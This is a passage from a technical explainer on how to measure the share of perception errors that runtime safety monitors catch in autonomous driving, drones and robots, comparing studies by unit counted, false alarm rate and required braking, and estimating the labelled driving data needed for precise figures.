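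Safety also depends on what the system does with a flagged box. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues delete it, and they note that deleting boxes can only lower the share of real objects that the detector finds. If the box contained a pedestrian, deleting it turns a correct detection into a missed object. A robot that keeps the box and slows down avoids this. In either case, the catch rates above cover only false boxes, not missed objects.

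### From wrong images to accidents

The runway study by Dario and colleagues counts missed runways as well as false boxes, and treats an image with either as wrong. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of ordinary test images. Besides the monitor of image statistics, they tested one that used the aircraft's position and angle to check for a normal approach, and another that compared the logits behind each reported box with those of correct detections. The logit monitor is the closest of the three to a confidence-based monitor.

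| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images flagged | All images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach position and angle | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Logits | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 41% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. But a monitor that flagged 41 per cent of the images at random would also have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. By this comparison, the first two monitors in the table did little better than chance on ordinary images, while the logit monitor caught about twice as many errors as random flagging would have.

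On corrupted images, the logit monitor's catch rate rose to 34 per cent under the strongest brightness change, stayed near 20 per cent under most blur and fog, and fell to 6 per cent under the strongest noise.

A monitor that catches most perception errors in a set of images may still prevent few accidents. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) measures safety gain (the hazard that a monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (how much of the mission is lost by using the monitor). Safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard gives the fraction of hazard that the monitor catches. What this fraction means depends on how engineers define the hazard.

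One study tested a monitor in a driving simulator where a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The monitor checked for low contrast and for bounding boxes that appeared suddenly, and did not use confidence. It caught 76 per cent of the frames with a detection error and flagged about 9 per cent of the correct frames, but it prevented only half of the collisions. Collisions occurred in 15 per cent of the 53 runs without the monitor, or about eight runs, so the collision result is based on a very small sample.

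The monitor also cut driving time by 80 per cent. An emergency stop ended the run in this set-up, so one early false alarm could eliminate nearly all the remaining frames. The simulated car stopped instantly, which made late alarms look more useful than they would be on a road.

A false alarm can even cause harm. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and the monitor rejected sites that looked unsafe. When Guerin and colleagues judged each candidate site separately, the monitor caught 80 per cent of the hazard. When they judged the site where the drone landed, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard, because rejecting a safe site sometimes left the drone with a worse option.

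### Weighting errors by the braking they would require

Most perception errors would not cause a crash. A detector that misses a parked car 50 metres away in another lane has made the same kind of mistake as one that misses a car 10 metres ahead, but a planner would respond very differently. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, weight a missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid it. For an object at distance R that moves at a steady speed, with a closing speed v and a reaction time r, the required braking is

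braking = v² / (2(R − v·r))

A car approaching a stationary object at 15 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, must brake at 3.2 metres per second squared if the object is 40 metres away and at 7.3 if it is 20 metres away. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical when the required braking reaches 4 metres per second squared and imminent when it exceeds 6. They score each missed object by the hardest braking it requires while the detector is missing it. They score falsely detected objects separately, by the total speed the car would lose by braking for them.

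On these measures, between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below the critical thresholds across three perception systems and two driving datasets. That share depends heavily on the test used to decide whether a collision is possible. The main test allows for a range of future movements but ignores lanes. It classed 2,946 missed objects on nuScenes as critical, but roughly 90 per cent of the cars among them were not in the vehicle's path. A stricter test, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, classed 47 as critical. It can overlook collisions that would follow from a later turn, so neither number is the true count.

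The choice between these tests could greatly change the catch fraction. If a monitor caught 40 of the 47 objects and none of the others, its catch fraction would be 85 per cent under the strict test and 1.4 per cent under the loose one.

The matching rule adds more uncertainty. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if the nearest prediction is more than 2 metres from its centre, but a planner might cope well with a box that is 2.1 metres off. Their measures also need the true positions of objects, so engineers can use them to evaluate a monitor afterwards but not to trigger an alarm while the vehicle is driving.

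Other weightings include more kinds of harm. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) considers an object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) instead measures how much an error changes the expected value that a planner assigns to its possible actions. This captures errors that matter only to a particular planner, but the result may not apply to other planners.

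Such links to planning are necessary because ordinary perception scores can miss dangerous errors. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found errors that left the perception score high but made a planner break driving rules. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its safety score against the collision rate in simulations where the vehicle reacts to what it perceives.

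*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) comes closer to measuring the fraction of errors a monitor catches, because it counts collisions. It tests monitors on planners that include their own perception stage. Depending on the test, 10.6 to 20.7 per cent of collisions involved an object that perception had missed, and 71 to 85 per cent involved objects it had detected. With false alarms held at a fixed level, one version of the monitor caught 57 to 66 per cent of the collisions with detected objects, and another caught 70 to 79 per cent.

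Collisions with missed objects were harder to detect at a low false alarm rate, but the monitors still caught some of them. Collisions are also an imperfect measure of perception errors. A planner can hit an object that perception has reported correctly, so catching a collision does not always mean catching a perception error.

### What fleet data can show

Disengagement records from test fleets are another possible source of evidence. An operator may record a disengagement when a car leaves automated mode during a test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) separates passive disengagements, which the system starts because it has detected a failure or danger, from active ones, which the human driver starts. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis of reports up to 2020 in which test drivers started 80 per cent of disengagements.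 If the passive share could be read as the fraction of their own failures that the systems caught, that fraction would be 20 per cent.

The system's share of disengagements does not show what fraction of failures it catches, because drivers also take over when they feel uncomfortable or want to be careful. Suppose drivers initiated 80 of 100 disengagements and the system initiated 20. If only 10 of the drivers' disengagements followed real failures and all 20 of the system's did, the system caught 20 of 30 failures, or 67 per cent. If all 80 of the drivers' disengagements followed real failures but 15 of the system's were false alarms, it caught 5 of 85, or 6 per cent. Neither calculation includes failures that neither the driver nor the system noticed, and many of the failures may have had nothing to do with perception.

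The public reports contain too little detail to settle this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the reports give the miles driven and very basic information about each event, but not the types of road. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a study that tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios but found that many lacked the information needed to reconstruct the event.

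Researchers could learn more from companies' own logs. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) explains that test drivers should also record failures with no immediate effect on driving, such as when the software reports an object that isn't there. But a driver watching the road may not know that the software has missed a pedestrian unless the car fails to slow down.

### Why the figures do not add up to one number

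The studies above variously count false boxes, wrong images, frames and collisions, and a fraction measured in one of these units cannot be converted into another. For example, if a detector misses a pedestrian for 30 frames and a monitor flags only the last 20, the monitor catches 67 per cent of the wrong frames. If the whole episode counts as one error, the monitor catches it only if the car can still stop after the first flag.

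| Study | Unit counted | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, KITTI | False boxes | 72% | 5% of correct boxes |
| Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, BDD100K | False boxes | 38% | 5% of correct boxes |
| Dario and colleagues, logit monitor | Images with an error | 20% | 8% of correct images |
| Guerin and colleagues, driving | Frames with an error | 76% | 9% of correct frames |
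| Guerin and colleagues, driving | Collisions | 50% | 80% of driving time lost |

Other results use different units and alarm rates, so an average of all these percentages would be meaningless. TRIM caught 80 per cent of frames with a missed object but also flagged half of the frames without one. Softmax confidence found about a third of the unknown obstacles on the road.

The fraction of errors a monitor catches depends on the mix of conditions, even when the unit and false alarm rate are the same. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of errors in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. It catches half of all errors if they are split evenly between the two, but only 26 per cent if 90 per cent of them happen in fog. A benchmark's mix reflects the data its creators collected, which may differ greatly from the conditions a robot operates in.

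### Data that would give an answer

To measure the catch fraction for one robot in one setting, engineers would need recordings of complete runs from normal use, including uneventful ones. They would also need a record of what was there, made independently of the robot's detector. Another type of sensor could help, and so could annotators who label the scene without seeing the detector's output. If the record depends on the detector, an object that the detector misses may be missing from the record too. For each output, the log should include the confidence score, the threshold and the time of any alarm.

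Engineers would then have to decide which errors could have caused harm and when the last chance to prevent that harm passed. They can do this by replaying each scene in a simulator with the perception error corrected. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a similar comparison for monitors. Researchers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then record the dangerous behaviour it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

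Engineers can estimate the fraction of harmful errors a monitor catches by labelling all its alarms and a random sample of the clips without an alarm. Labelling only the alarms would leave out every error the monitor missed, and a collection of crashes would not work either, as Tesla's figure of three in nine showed. Suppose the engineers find 40 harmful errors among the alarms and three in a random one-thousandth of the clips without an alarm. The best estimate is that the monitor missed 3,000 harmful errors and caught 40 of 3,040, or 1.3 per cent. But with only three errors in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 600 to 8,800, so the fraction caught could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 per cent.

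Even when engineers can label everything, the number of harmful episodes limits how precisely they can measure the catch fraction. To measure a fraction of about 90 per cent to within 5 percentage points, they would need about 140 independent episodes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches at least 99 per cent, they would need about 300 independent episodes with no misses. If a vehicle had one such episode every 10,000 kilometres, collecting 300 would take about 3 million kilometres of labelled driving. The result would apply only to that version of the software and that mix of roads and weather.
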